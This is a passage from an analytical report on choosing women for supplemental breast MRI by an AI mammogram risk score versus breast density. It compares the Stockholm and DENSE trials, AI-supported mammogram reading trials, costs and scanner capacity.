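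A lower yield in later rounds is expected either way, so it doesn't show that the first round overdiagnosed cancers.

### Counting every cancer in both groups

Researchers can separate lead time from overdiagnosis by following both groups for long enough and counting all cancers, including those found by the MRI. Cancers that MRI simply found earlier will eventually appear in the control group too, while overdiagnosed ones never will. The next table uses the same invented group of 1,000 women, in which 10 tumours a year become visible on MRI and each surfaces four years later, but adds five harmless tumours that only MRI would find.

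| Time since the single MRI | Total cancers, MRI group | Total cancers, control group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the scan | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 years | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 years | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| 6 years | 65 | 60 | 5 |

The gap at two years reflects both lead time and overdiagnosis, and only the five extra diagnoses that remain after four years are overdiagnosis. If the women had an MRI every two years, each scan would bring more diagnoses forward and keep the gap open, so researchers would have to follow both groups for several years after the last scan to measure overdiagnosis. Repeated rounds would be more useful for testing whether MRI prevents advanced cancer. If it does, the MRI group should have fewer large or node-positive tumours than the control group from the second round onwards, even including those found by MRI.

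Neither Hall nor Gudmundsson gives the total number of cancers in either Stockholm group. The estimates above suggest that, by 27 months, the control group had about 24 to 27 cancers and the MRI group had at least 39. That difference is compatible with no overdiagnosis or with a good deal of it.

Even ten years of follow-up might not show precisely how many cancers were overdiagnosed. If each group had about 100 cancers by then, chance alone could make the groups' totals differ by up to about 25 in either direction, enough to hide 10 overdiagnosed cancers among the original 36.

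## Choosing women by AI score or by breast density

Supplemental MRI raises the same doubts about overdiagnosis and whether it reduces deaths, however women are chosen for it. The AI score is worth using only if it selects women better than a simpler rule would. The main alternative is breast density, which is supported by a much larger randomised trial.

### The DENSE trial

*Supplemental MRI Screening for Women with Extremely Dense Breast Tissue* (Bakker, de Lange and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the Dutch DENSE trial, which enrolled 40,373 women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram. The researchers invited 8,061 of them, chosen at random, to have an MRI and left the other 32,312 to ordinary screening. The invitation halved the rate of interval cancers over the next two years, to 2.5 per 1,000 screenings compared with 5.0 in the other group.

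Only 59% of the invited women accepted. There were four interval cancers among the women who had the scan (0.8 per 1,000) and 16 among those who declined (4.9 per 1,000). The women who declined had almost the same rate as the women who were not invited, so those who accepted had probably started with a similar risk.

MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, and 0.1% of the women had an adverse event during or just after the scan. Salim and colleagues note that the European Society of Breast Imaging recommended in 2022 that women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts have an MRI at least every four years. By 2024, no national programme had added these scans, mainly because of cost. A second trial, DENSE-2, began in November 2024, according to DenseBreast-info's *Can Faster Supplemental Screening Reduce Missed Breast Cancers* (2026).

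### Comparing the two trials fairly

Hall reports that interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000 in the Stockholm trial and by 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The randomised difference in DENSE was 2.5 per 1,000. The 4.1 figure matches the gap between the women who declined the scan (4.9) and those who had it (0.8). It is still a reasonable estimate of the reduction among women who have the scan, since dividing the randomised difference by the 59% who accepted gives 4.2.

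DENSE randomised women before inviting any of them for MRI, so its randomised result includes the 41% who declined the scan. The Stockholm trial randomised only women who had already agreed to take part, and 84% of those assigned to MRI had the scan. The table shows how much the comparison depends on which women are in the denominator.

| Fall in interval cancers per 1,000 | DENSE | ScreenTrustMRI | Ratio |
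|---|---|---|---|
| Women randomised | 2.5 | 19.4 | 7.8 |
| Women scanned | 4.1 | 19.4 to 23 | 4.7 to 5.6 |
| Women invited | 2.5 | 5.6 to 6.7 | 2.2 to 2.7 |

The Stockholm figures are ranges because it is unclear whether the 19.4 refers to the women who had an MRI or to everyone assigned to one. The last row assumes the hospital offers MRI to every woman who consents and that the 66% who did not take part get no benefit. For a health service inviting women, the advantage over DENSE is therefore two- to threefold, far less than the randomised results suggest.

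The order of randomisation could also inflate the 19.4. The DENSE control group was a cross-section of women with extremely dense breasts who received no invitation. The Stockholm controls were volunteers who knew they were missing a scan, so higher risk or extra vigilance could have raised their number of interval cancers. There was no sign in DENSE that higher-risk women were more likely to volunteer, but the 34% who consented in Stockholm may be less typical than the 59% who accepted in the Netherlands.

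MRI seems to have worked about equally well in both trials. The most likely Stockholm counts (15 interval cancers in 652 control women and two in 559 women scanned) give a reduction of 84%, as do the DENSE rates of 4.9 and 0.8 per 1,000. On these figures, the Stockholm trial prevented more interval cancers per 1,000 women because more occurred without MRI (23 per 1,000 in its control group, compared with 5 in the Dutch one).

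Choosing women by AI score probably accounts for only part of that difference. In the test on old mammograms, the top 8% by AI score included 2.4 times as many interval cancers as the top 8% by density and age. But the AI group had only 8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations, 1.6 times the rate in the DENSE control group, so the rest of the excess in the Stockholm trial must have other causes.

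Salim and colleagues' claim that AI selection is nearly four times as efficient as density calls for similar caution. It compares 64.4 cancers per 1,000 scans in ScreenTrustMRI with 16.5 in DENSE. Allowing for chance in both trials, the ratio could be from about 2.7 to 5.7. DENSE also had a low detection rate for a study of this kind. Salim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of supplemental screening in women with dense breasts that found a pooled MRI rate of 25.7 per 1,000, and the ScreenTrustMRI rate is 2.5 times that.

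One comparison with DENSE is reassuring about overdiagnosis. DENSE found about 79 cancers and prevented about 20 interval cancers, or about four cancers found for each interval cancer prevented. In Stockholm, the ratio was about three to one. If Stockholm's higher detection rate came mainly from harmless tumours, its ratio should have been higher than that in DENSE. However, both ratios are imprecise.

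### Who would gain and who would lose a scan

Software graded the density of all 59,354 mammograms in the Stockholm trial's source population, so the table can show how far the two methods agree. The last column shows what would happen if a health service that offered MRI to every woman with density D switched to the AI score.

| Density | Women | High AI score | Share with a high score | Effect of switching to the score |
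|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (almost all fat) | 6,927 | 8 | 0.1% | 8 gain a scan |
| B | 19,170 | 358 | 1.9% | 358 gain a scan |
| C | 27,742 | 3,055 | 11.0% | 3,055 gain a scan |
| D (extremely dense) | 5,515 | 682 | 12.4% | 682 keep a scan, 4,833 lose it |

Together, the two methods would select 8,936 women, but both would select only 682 of them. If the score and density D were unrelated, this overlap would be about 380. Most of the women selected only by AI score have density C, and women with density C were almost as likely to have a high score as women with density D.

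Hall quotes the *Lancet* paper's statement that the AI found high-risk women "across the full spectrum of breast density". This is only loosely true, because 91% of the high-score group had density C or D. The registered masking condition may have contributed by excluding many of the women with density A or B, who made up 44% of the population.

Women with less dense breasts still have a fair number of interval cancers. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* covers 55,010 British women who had mammograms between 2017 and 2020. Of the 259 interval cancers with a known density, 27% were in women with density D, 42% in women with C, and 31% in women with A or B. The AI score would therefore help women with density C most, since a rule based on extreme density excludes them, and would help women with A or B little.

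In the MRI results, too, breast density had no clear relationship with the detection rate among women with high AI scores. Radiologists graded the amount of glandular tissue on each MRI, and 31 of the 36 cancers were in women whose tissue they did not consider extremely dense. The detection rate was 87 per 1,000 scans in women with scattered glandular tissue (18 of 206), 45 in the next category up (13 of 288) and 85 in the densest (5 of 59).

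The MRI grades do not match the mammogram grades well. On MRI, 37% of the scanned women had scattered glandular tissue, which corresponds to density B, but only 9% of the high-score group had density B on their mammograms. A density rule can select different women depending on who or what does the grading.

Combining the trials gives a rough estimate of the benefit that the 4,833 women who lose a scan would miss. If Swedish women with density D have 5.0 interval cancers per 1,000, like the DENSE control group, the 5,515 of them would have about 28. Some of these cancers would be in the 682 women who also have a high score, and the rest in the women who lose their scan. The split depends on the interval cancer rate in high-score women, so the table uses two values for that rate.

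| Interval cancers per 1,000 high-score women | Interval cancers among the 3,421 who gain a scan | Interval cancers among the 4,833 who lose a scan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the lowest rate that fits the trial's control group) | 68 | 14 |
| 8 (the rate in the old Stockholm mammograms) | 27 | 22 |

At the higher rate, switching to the score is clearly worthwhile. At the lower rate, the numbers of interval cancers are nearly equal, and the main advantage is that the hospital would scan about 1,400 fewer women. In both cases, the women who would no longer get a scan would have 3 to 5 interval cancers per 1,000, still above the Swedish average of about 2. It would therefore not be safe to tell a woman with extremely dense breasts that she has nothing to worry about because her score is low.

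A health service could also offer MRI to women whom either method selects. That would be 15% of women with a normal mammogram, about twice as many as the AI score alone selects.

### How much late detection the score captures

The trial's rates come from women with high scores, a small part of the screened population. Estimating how much late detection the method could prevent overall also requires the rate in everyone else. Gudmundsson gives that rate as just under 3 per 1,000, and the table uses 2.9.

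| Group | Women | Late detections per 1,000 without MRI | Late detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 4,555 | 26.1 | 119 |
| Low score | 55,255 | 2.9 | 160 |
| All | 59,810 | 4.7 | 279 |

On these figures, the 7.6% of women with high scores have 43% of the late detections. Because the rate of 26.1 is probably based on only 17 women, the true share could be from about 31% to 54%. The other late detections are in women with low scores, whom the method does not select for MRI.

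Offering MRI to the high-score group would not prevent all 119. In the trial, the offer reduced late detection by 21.3 per 1,000. If it did the same for all 4,555 women, it would prevent 97 late detections, or 35% of the total. If only 34% of them agreed to take part, as in the trial, it would prevent about 33, or 12%. With the 59% uptake seen in DENSE, it would prevent about 24%. Uptake therefore matters at least as much as any likely improvement in the AI.

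These calculations assume that late detections are as common among the women who declined as among the volunteers in the control group, but there are signs that they are less common. At the usual Swedish rate of 2 interval cancers per 1,000, the 59,810 women would have about 120. If high-score women as a whole had the control group's rate of at least 20 per 1,000, they would have at least 91 interval cancers, or three-quarters of the total. In the old mammograms, the top 8% of scores included only a third.

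In the old mammograms, women outside the top 8% had about 2.7 late detections per 1,000, close to the trial's figure for the low-score group. Only the control group differed markedly from the old data, with 26 per 1,000 compared with 18. If 18 is the better estimate for high-score women in general, they have about 34% of all late detections instead of 43%, and offering MRI to all of them would prevent 25% to 30% of the total. The estimate of an eighth changes much less, because it depends mainly on women who volunteer.

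At the uptake each trial achieved, a density programme would probably prevent a similar share of late detections to the AI programme, but it would need more scans. Women with density D have between 16% and 27% of all interval cancers in the Dutch, Spanish and British data. Halving their interval cancers, as the invitation to MRI did in the DENSE trial, would prevent 8% to 13% of the total. The comparison with the AI programme's 12% is only approximate, because that figure is for late detection, which is a broader outcome. In a population the size of Stockholm's, the density programme would need about 3,250 scans and the AI programme about 1,320.

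### Other scores based on the mammogram

AISmartDensity is one of several scores designed to predict cancer from a normal mammogram. The evidence on the others is retrospective. Researchers ran the software on stored images and checked who later had cancer. Such studies can show how well a score ranks women, but nobody in them had an MRI because of the score.

In *Assessing Breast Cancer Risk by Combining AI for Lesion Detection and Mammographic Texture*, Lauritzen and colleagues (2023) added a model of breast texture to a commercial cancer detector, a combination similar to AISmartDensity's, and tested it on 119,650 Danish women. The 10% with the highest scores had 44% of the interval cancers, compared with 32% for AISmartDensity's top 8% in the old Stockholm mammograms. Part of the difference is due to 10% being a larger group, and the two tests used different women and machines, so they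 do not establish which score is better.

Mirai has the strongest published figures. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a concordance index, a measure similar to AUC, of 0.76 to 0.81 in test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. AISmartDensity's AUC was 0.72, but its Stockholm test excluded women whom radiologists had recalled. A test is easier if it includes cancers that radiologists could already see on the same mammogram. Mirai's AUC for cancer within five years was only 0.67 in the separate comparison that excluded current cancers. The same review cautions that evidence on interval and fast-growing cancers is still developing, and those cancers matter most for supplemental MRI.

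Scores of this kind measure more than density. *Investigating the relationship between breast cancer risk factors and an AI-generated mammographic texture feature* compares 292 American women who had breast cancer with 561 who did not. The odds of cancer were 1.92 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the texture score, and 1.85 times as high after adjustment for density. If the score mostly measured density, the adjustment would have removed most of the association.

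A study of Lunit's Insight MMG, the detector that contributes to AISmartDensity's cancer signs score, also linked its scores to later cancer in women with different breast densities. Applied Radiology's *AI-Enhanced Mammography Improves Risk Prediction in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes results from 67,000 women at two successive screenings. The 451 women who had cancer by the second screening had an average score of 15.4 at the first, compared with 6.7 for the others. Among those who developed cancer, the average first score was 17.6 for those with dense breasts and 13.8 for those without.

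The article also reports an 80% increase in predictive accuracy, but this seems to come from the average score rising from 15.4 to 73.9 by the second screening. By then the women had a cancer for the software to detect, so the rise does not measure prediction. Only the earlier scores are relevant to whether the software could have chosen these women for MRI.

ProFound AI Risk, a commercial score that the US regulator has cleared, did less well in a harder test. In *From pixels to pathology*, Zhang, Elabeid and colleagues (2026) studied 1,509 American women who had a biopsy in 2021, 508 of whom had cancer. The score from the previous year's mammogram had an AUC of 0.62 for distinguishing women with cancer from those with benign findings. All the women had a finding suspicious enough for a biopsy, which makes them harder to tell apart than women in the general population. But the women with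 cancer were about ten years older on average, and the score takes age into account, so age may account for part of the AUC.

Zhang and colleagues also found lower scores before high-grade tumours than before low-grade ones (an average of 0.62 compared with 0.73), although the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age and other factors. AISmartDensity also gave lower scores before high-grade tumours in the old Stockholm mammograms, so this weakness may be common to scores based on a single mammogram.

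Comparing a woman's successive mammograms might help in choosing women for MRI. Imaging Technology News' *Researchers* (2026) covers a study in *Radiology* in which image-based risk scores changed differently over time in women who developed cancer than in those who did not. Most women in a screening programme have earlier mammograms on file, so a hospital could use such changes without extra examinations.

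### The missing head-to-head trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned women to be selected by AI or by density. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that their trial cannot compare the two, because every woman in it had a high AI score. No trial has compared the AI with a simpler rule, such as age, either. In J-START, a Japanese trial that Strand describes in the 2025 review, women aged 40 to 49 had either mammography alone or mammography with ultrasound, regardless of density. The group that had ultrasound had around half as many interval cancers.

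A comparison of the two methods could leave out the women both methods select, since they would have an MRI either way. Researchers would need to study the two groups on which the methods disagree: women with density D and a low score, and women with a high score and density A, B or C. If they randomised the women in each group to MRI or ordinary screening, they could see in which group MRI prevented more late detections. In a population the size of Stockholm's, these groups contain about 8,250 women before anyone declines.

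The Karolinska researchers could answer part of the question without scanning anyone else. They have density grades for the whole source population and a late-detection rate for the low-score group. They could calculate that rate separately for the group's 4,833 women with density D, who would lose a scan. For now, the rate for these women can only be estimated from Dutch data.

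## Whether a second look at the mammogram would do as well

AISmartDensity may outperform breast density partly because it picks up tumours that are already visible on the mammogram. One of the score's three components measures signs of cancer in the images, which a density grade does not. One objection to the method is therefore that a radiologist might find these tumours by looking at the mammogram again, or might have found them the first time with the help of AI. Either would cost much less than an MRI.

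### The trial's own mammograms

Salim and colleagues write that some of the trial's mammograms showed subtle suspicious findings in hindsight. They suggest that radiologists could re-read the images of every woman with a very high score, which might reduce the number of MRI scans.

The researchers planned a reader study of all the trial's examinations to find out whether radiologists would have recalled these women without hindsight. Strand's April 2026 report on the project gives no results from the reader study.

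A second look would have to work very well to make the MRI redundant. If it found half of the 36 cancers, the other 18 would still be among about 540 women, and MRI would find 33 cancers per 1,000 scans, twice the rate in the Dutch DENSE trial. Radiologists would have to find about 27 of the 36 on the mammograms to bring the MRI yield down to the Dutch level. That seems unlikely, because in 16 of the 36 women the masking or risk score was higher than the score for cancer signs.

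### High scores before a cancer is found

In a Norwegian study, software flagged about 40% of the mammograms that preceded a cancer. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, ran a commercial cancer detector called Transpara on stored mammograms from 2010 to 2018. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. Of 305 interval cancers, 122 (40.0%) had the top score on the last screening mammogram before diagnosis. Among women whose cancer was found at a later screening round, 312 of 745 earlier mammograms (41.9%) had the top score. In the densest breasts, 17 of 35 interval cancers had it, so the software can flag some of these cancers even in dense tissue.

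However, 9.1% of the normal examinations also had the top score, and normal examinations far outnumber the others. The table applies the Norwegian percentages to 1,000 women with a normal mammogram, using the Swedish rates of 2 interval cancers and 5 next-round cancers per 1,000.

| What happens later | Women | Women with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer | 2 | 0.8 |
| Cancer found at the next round | 5 | 2.1 |
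| No cancer | 993 | 90.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 93.3 |

A hospital that recalled women on the score alone would call back about 93 per 1,000. About three of them would have a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next round, and fewer than one would have an interval cancer. Radiologists working without AI in the Swedish MASAI trial, described below, recalled only 19 women per 1,000, so the number of recalls would rise almost sixfold. (The odds look much better in the Norwegian sample itself, because the researchers included only about ten normal examinations for each cancer.)

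A radiologist would therefore have to look at the high-scoring images and decide which women to recall. The Norwegian figures suggest that this is hard. In Norway, a mammogram that either radiologist finds suspicious goes to a consensus meeting. Of the 434 top-scoring mammograms that preceded a cancer, 109 had gone to one at the time. The radiologists dismissed the findings in 78 of these and recalled the other 31 women, but further tests did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

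Those radiologists did not have the software's marks, and some may have been worried about a different part of the breast. Even so, a second look had already failed in a quarter of the cases that the software scored highest. Neither reader had found the other 325 mammograms suspicious, and a prompt from AI might help most with these.

### Without the images a cancer detector would flag

The 2024 *Radiology* paper on AISmartDensity includes a more direct test of the objection. The researchers imagined a hospital that already used their cancer signs model as a reader, and assumed that the hospital would find every cancer among the examinations with the top 4% of that model's scores. They removed those examinations from the old Stockholm data and tested the full AISmartDensity score on the rest. The density measure in the table is again the area of dense tissue combined with age.

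| Measure | AISmartDensity, all examinations | AISmartDensity, without the flagged 4% | Density, all examinations | Density, without the flagged 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Later cancers in the top 8% | 152 of 455 (33%) | 73 of 353 (21%) | 57 of 455 (13%) | 47 of 353 (13%) |
| Positive predictive value | 2.91% | 1.46% | 1.09% | 0.94% |
| Women selected per later cancer | 34 | 69 | 92 | 107 |

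The objection is therefore partly right. The flagged 4% contained 102 of the 455 later cancers, and without them a hospital would have to scan twice as many women for each cancer. The trial needed between 15 and 16 scans per cancer, so the same change would raise that to about 31, which is still about half the 61 that DENSE needed.

The true increase would probably be smaller. Some of the cancers that MRI found would otherwise have gone undetected for more than three years, and such tumours are less likely to show on the mammogram. Removing the flagged examinations also made room in the top 8% for women with lower scores, whereas with a fixed cut-off like the trial's, the hospital would scan fewer women. At the extreme, if all the flagged examinations had been in the original top 8%, those left would include one later cancer for every 52 women instead of every 69.

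AI reading weakens the case for choosing women by this score more than it weakens the case for MRI. AISmartDensity's positive predictive value was 2.7 times that of density before the removal and about one and a half times afterwards. The paper reports the remaining difference as statistically significant, but its analysis counts resampled copies as separate women. The 353 cancers come from only about 200 women, and with that number the difference between 21% and 13% is of borderline significance.

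### AI in the first reading

MASAI, a randomised trial in southern Sweden, tested AI as part of the first reading. It randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In one group, Transpara (the same version as in the Norwegian study) scored each mammogram before the radiologists read it. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the screen. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

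ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) covers the final results, which appeared in January 2026 after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier results.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
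| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% less reading, with almost no increase in false alarms. The differences in cancers found and in reading are both much larger than chance would produce.

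The 12% fall in interval cancers is much less certain. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, according to the title of its final paper, as given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The goal of such a trial is to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. That was a sensible goal for a method that removes one of the two radiologists from most readings, but a trial can meet it without enrolling enough women to show that the new method is better.

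A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The falls in large and aggressive interval cancers could also be due to chance. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to demonstrate a 12% reduction at these rates. ecancer's report that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12% is therefore too strong, although the trial gives good evidence that AI support does not cause a large increase.

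AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening round, or never. Finding more cancers on the mammogram raises the same questions about lead time and overdiagnosis as finding them on MRI.

British studies also suggest that AI improves detection. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes research on 175,000 women in which AI detected more cancers than human readers, with fewer false positives. *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education, reports a 10.4% increase in an evaluation whose team included the software company Kheiron.

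### Using both in one programme

A screening programme could use AI in both ways. One AI system could help radiologists read every mammogram and decide whom to recall. AISmartDensity could then score the mammograms that the radiologists passed as normal, and the hospital could offer MRI to the women with the highest scores.

MRI would find fewer tumours, because the radiologists would already have caught some of those with visible signs. The cancer signs component would also become partly redundant, so the developers might need to give masking and risk more weight and set a new cut-off.

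MASAI gives a rough idea of how much benefit would remain. Its AI-supported group had 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. Even if that whole reduction had been among the 6.9% of women with the highest AISmartDensity scores, it would be only about 3 per 1,000 of them. The control group in the Stockholm trial had at least 20 interval cancers per 1,000, so most of those that MRI prevented would still occur with AI reading alone. If the high-score group as a whole has only 8 per 1,000, as in the old mammograms, AI reading could prevent about a third of them. Both estimates could be considerably too high or too low because the MASAI result is so uncertain.

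The analysis without flagged images gives a more pessimistic estimate. If AI reading halved late detections among high-score women, and MRI prevented the same proportion of the remaining late detections, a hospital would have to offer MRI to about 94 women, instead of 47, to prevent one late detection.

ScreenTrustMRI cannot show which estimate is closer, because radiologists read all its mammograms without AI. An AI reader might have caught some of the cancers that MRI found and some of those detected late in the control group. This matters for Swedish hospitals considering the method now, because Lund University reports that many regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported reading.

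The Karolinska researchers may already have the data to narrow the range, because the commercial detector Insight MMG scored every examination in the trial as part of AISmartDensity. They could count how many of the 36 women whose cancers MRI found, and how many of the roughly 17 controls whose cancers were detected late, had scores high enough for an AI reader to flag.

The two approaches can also be combined. In the old Stockholm data, the 4% of examinations with the most signs of cancer were followed by 39 cancers per 1,000, compared with 29 per 1,000 for AISmartDensity's top 8%. A woman in that 4% would be a particularly good candidate for MRI if a radiologist looked at her mammogram again and still found no reason to recall her.

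### The British trial

A much larger test of AI reading, called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), has just begun. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster* (2026) reported on 23 November that British researchers would test whether AI helps radiologists detect breast cancer. A Chinese news report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), says the trial has £10 million in public funding and that Cambridgeshire is the first of 30 planned sites.

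ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registration, sets a target of 660,000 women. The researchers will randomise whole clinic days to one of three ways of reading mammograms:

- Two human experts read every mammogram, as they do now.
- One expert reads the mammogram, and AI replaces the second reader.
- AI scores the mammogram first, and one or two experts then read it, depending on the score.

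EDITH will be a large test of a compulsory second look, because every mammogram in its third group with a very high AI score will go to arbitration, where another expert or a panel makes the final decision. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, cites a related French study in which Tourasse and colleagues used AI to check for missed cancers in mammograms that radiologists had classified as normal or benign.

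Unlike MASAI, EDITH is designed to show that AI is better at finding cancer, detecting at least one more per 1,000 women. It is also designed to show that AI adds no more than two recalls per 1,000. The women will not know which group they are in, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), so knowing cannot make some of them report symptoms sooner, as it could have in the Stockholm trial.

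The researchers will count interval cancers over three years as a secondary outcome. Each group will have about 220,000 women, but the trial would need about 290,000 per group to have a good chance of detecting a 12% reduction, even if the longer follow-up doubled the interval cancer rate seen in MASAI. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028, so the interval cancer figures cannot be complete before late 2031. None of the three groups includes supplemental MRI.

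## Cost, scanner capacity and approval

AI-supported reading saves radiologists' time, but supplemental MRI takes up scanners, staff and money, so much of the case for the AI score is economic. In the *Lancet* paper, quoted by Hall, the researchers argue that the score lets health services target MRI "towards women most likely to benefit". According to Gudmundsson, they also say that its cost-effectiveness still needs study.

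### The cost of finding a cancer

The 2024 trial paper includes a simple cost comparison, which Salim and colleagues describe as ad hoc. They assumed that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram and worked out the cost of finding one cancer at different detection rates. With one mammogram as the unit of cost, the formula is:

cost per cancer = cost of one examination × 1,000 / cancers found per 1,000 examinations

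The table applies it to several detection rates, two of which are rough estimates. One assumes AI reading would halve the MRI yield, as removing the flagged mammograms did in the old Stockholm data. The other assumes the yield of a second scan would fall as steeply as it did in DENSE.

| Examination | Cancers per 1,000 | Cost per cancer, in mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography in Sweden | 5 | 200 |
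| MRI chosen by AI score, first scan | 64 | 155 |
| The same, after AI-supported reading (estimate) | 32 | 310 |
| MRI chosen by AI score, second scan (estimate) | 23 | 435 |
| MRI chosen by density (DENSE), first scan | 16.5 | 606 |

On a first scan, MRI chosen by AI score costs slightly less per cancer detected than mammography. Given the confidence interval for the detection rate, the MRI cost per cancer could be anywhere from 114 to 214 times the price of a mammogram, so Salim and colleagues are right to call the two costs similar. The result also depends on the assumed price of an MRI, since mammography is cheaper per cancer if an MRI costs more than about 13 times as much as a mammogram.

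A first MRI finds more cancers than later ones, so a fairer comparison with established mammography would include at least one repeat scan. Scanning 1,000 women twice would find about 87 cancers, and each cancer found would cost about as much as 230 mammograms.

The comparison also leaves out the tests that follow a suspicious scan. Adding just the repeat MRI scans for unresolved findings would raise the cost per cancer from 155 to about 174 mammograms. But mammography leads to further tests too. Radiologists working without AI in the MASAI trial recalled 3.9 women for each cancer they found, compared with 2.6 after MRI in Stockholm. A recall after MRI probably costs more, so it is hard to tell which method the omission favors.

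Software is another missing cost, because the AI has to score every normal mammogram to select a few women for MRI. For each cancer that MRI finds, the AI would score about 225 mammograms if every selected woman had the scan, and about 775 at the trial's uptake. If scoring cost 5% of the price of a mammogram (an invented figure), it would add the price of about 11 mammograms to the cost of finding each cancer in the first case, and about 39 in the second.

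### Cost per year of healthy life

Health economists usually compare programmes by their cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year with illness or side effects counts as less.

Two programmes can have the same cost per cancer found and still differ greatly on this measure. Suppose that both spend the price of 155 mammograms on each cancer found. In one, earlier treatment gives one in ten of the women diagnosed another 15 years of life, an average of 1.5 years per cancer found. In the other, it does so for one in 50, an average of 0.3 years. A year of life then costs as much as about 103 mammograms in the first programme and 517 in the second. Overdiagnosis widens the difference between the two measures, because an overdiagnosed cancer lowers the cost per cancer found but the woman loses QALYs from treatment she did not need.

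Salim and colleagues cite an estimate, based on DENSE, that offering MRI every three years to women with extremely dense breasts would cost €37,181 per QALY. They expect AI selection to cost much less per QALY, because it found nearly four times as many cancers per scan. The size of the difference depends on what determines the benefit of a scan, so the next table divides €37,181 by three possible ratios.

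| Measure of a scan's benefit | AI selection compared with DENSE | Implied cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 3.9 times | €9,500 |
| Interval cancers prevented in the two trials | 4.7 to 5.6 times | €6,600 to €7,900 |
| Interval cancers expected without MRI, using the old Stockholm mammograms | 1.6 times | €23,000 |

AI selection looks cheaper on every measure, but these figures are crude. They are based on the assumption that AI selection's advantage on a first scan would last through later rounds, which the Stockholm trial did not test. Two other assumptions are that overdiagnosis is no more common than in DENSE and that treatment costs change in proportion to everything else.

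There seems to be no published cost-effectiveness study of choosing women for MRI by AI score. The closest Swedish work is *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI-assisted reading of mammograms with double reading. It uses a Markov model, which moves a simulated group of women between health states in one-year steps. Economists could extend such a model to supplemental MRI, but they would need the stage of every cancer in both Stockholm groups, including those found by MRI, and a realistic estimate of what a second scan would find.

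### How many scans a programme would need

In the 2026 figures, 7.6% of women with a normal mammogram had a high score. A programme with 100,000 women with normal mammograms would invite about 7,600 of them for MRI, or about 6,900 using the 2024 paper's share. If all 7,600 accepted, hospitals would need to carry out about 7,600 scans. If 34% accepted, hospitals would book about 2,600 scans and, with the trial's rate of missed appointments, carry out about 2,200.

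Choosing women by density would take more scans. About 9.3% of the women in the Stockholm source population had density D. Per 100,000 women, that would mean 9,300 invitations and, at the 59% uptake in DENSE, about 5,500 scans.

The trial's scan takes 12 minutes, but staff also have to place a needle for the contrast and position the woman. With half-hour appointments, 7,600 scans would take 3,800 hours, enough to occupy about two scanners running eight hours a day, 230 days a year. At the trial's uptake, the scans would take about 60% of one scanner's time. Repeat scans for unresolved findings could add as much as 12%.

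Radiologists would also have to read the scans, and with two readers per scan, 7,600 scans mean 15,200 readings. A programme that also introduced AI-supported reading could offset this work, because in MASAI it saved about 91,000 mammogram readings per 100,000 women. Total reading time would fall if an MRI took less than about six times as long to read as a mammogram. However, not every radiologist who reads mammograms can read breast MRI, and the programme would still need scanners and staff to run them.

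### Shorter scans and contrast-enhanced mammography

An abbreviated MRI, which takes fewer sets of images, can reduce the demand on MRI scanners. So can contrast-enhanced mammography, in which staff inject an iodine-based contrast agent and take X-rays at two energies. A computer combines the X-rays to show where the agent has collected. Like MRI, this can reveal a tumour by its blood supply, but it uses mammography equipment. Strand names it as an alternative to MRI for women with a high AI score.

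DENSE-2 is testing both methods in women aged 49 to 72 with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram. DenseBreast-info reports that 15 hospitals in the Dutch screening programme are taking part, and that the abbreviated MRI takes about five minutes. The researchers plan to assign 6,000 women to each type of scan and 24,000 to mammography alone. They had recruited 73% of the women by April 2026 and expect to finish in 2027. If they count interval cancers over two years, as DENSE did, complete results cannot be available before 2029.

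The researchers randomise women before asking for consent, so that women in the control group do not change their behaviour because of their assignment. This avoids a weakness of the Stockholm trial, where women in the control group knew they were missing an MRI. If either scan halves the interval cancer rate, as the offer of MRI did in DENSE, there would be about 15 interval cancers instead of 30 among the 6,000 women assigned to it. The trial has a reasonable chance of detecting a difference that large, but little chance of showing which scan prevents more interval cancers.

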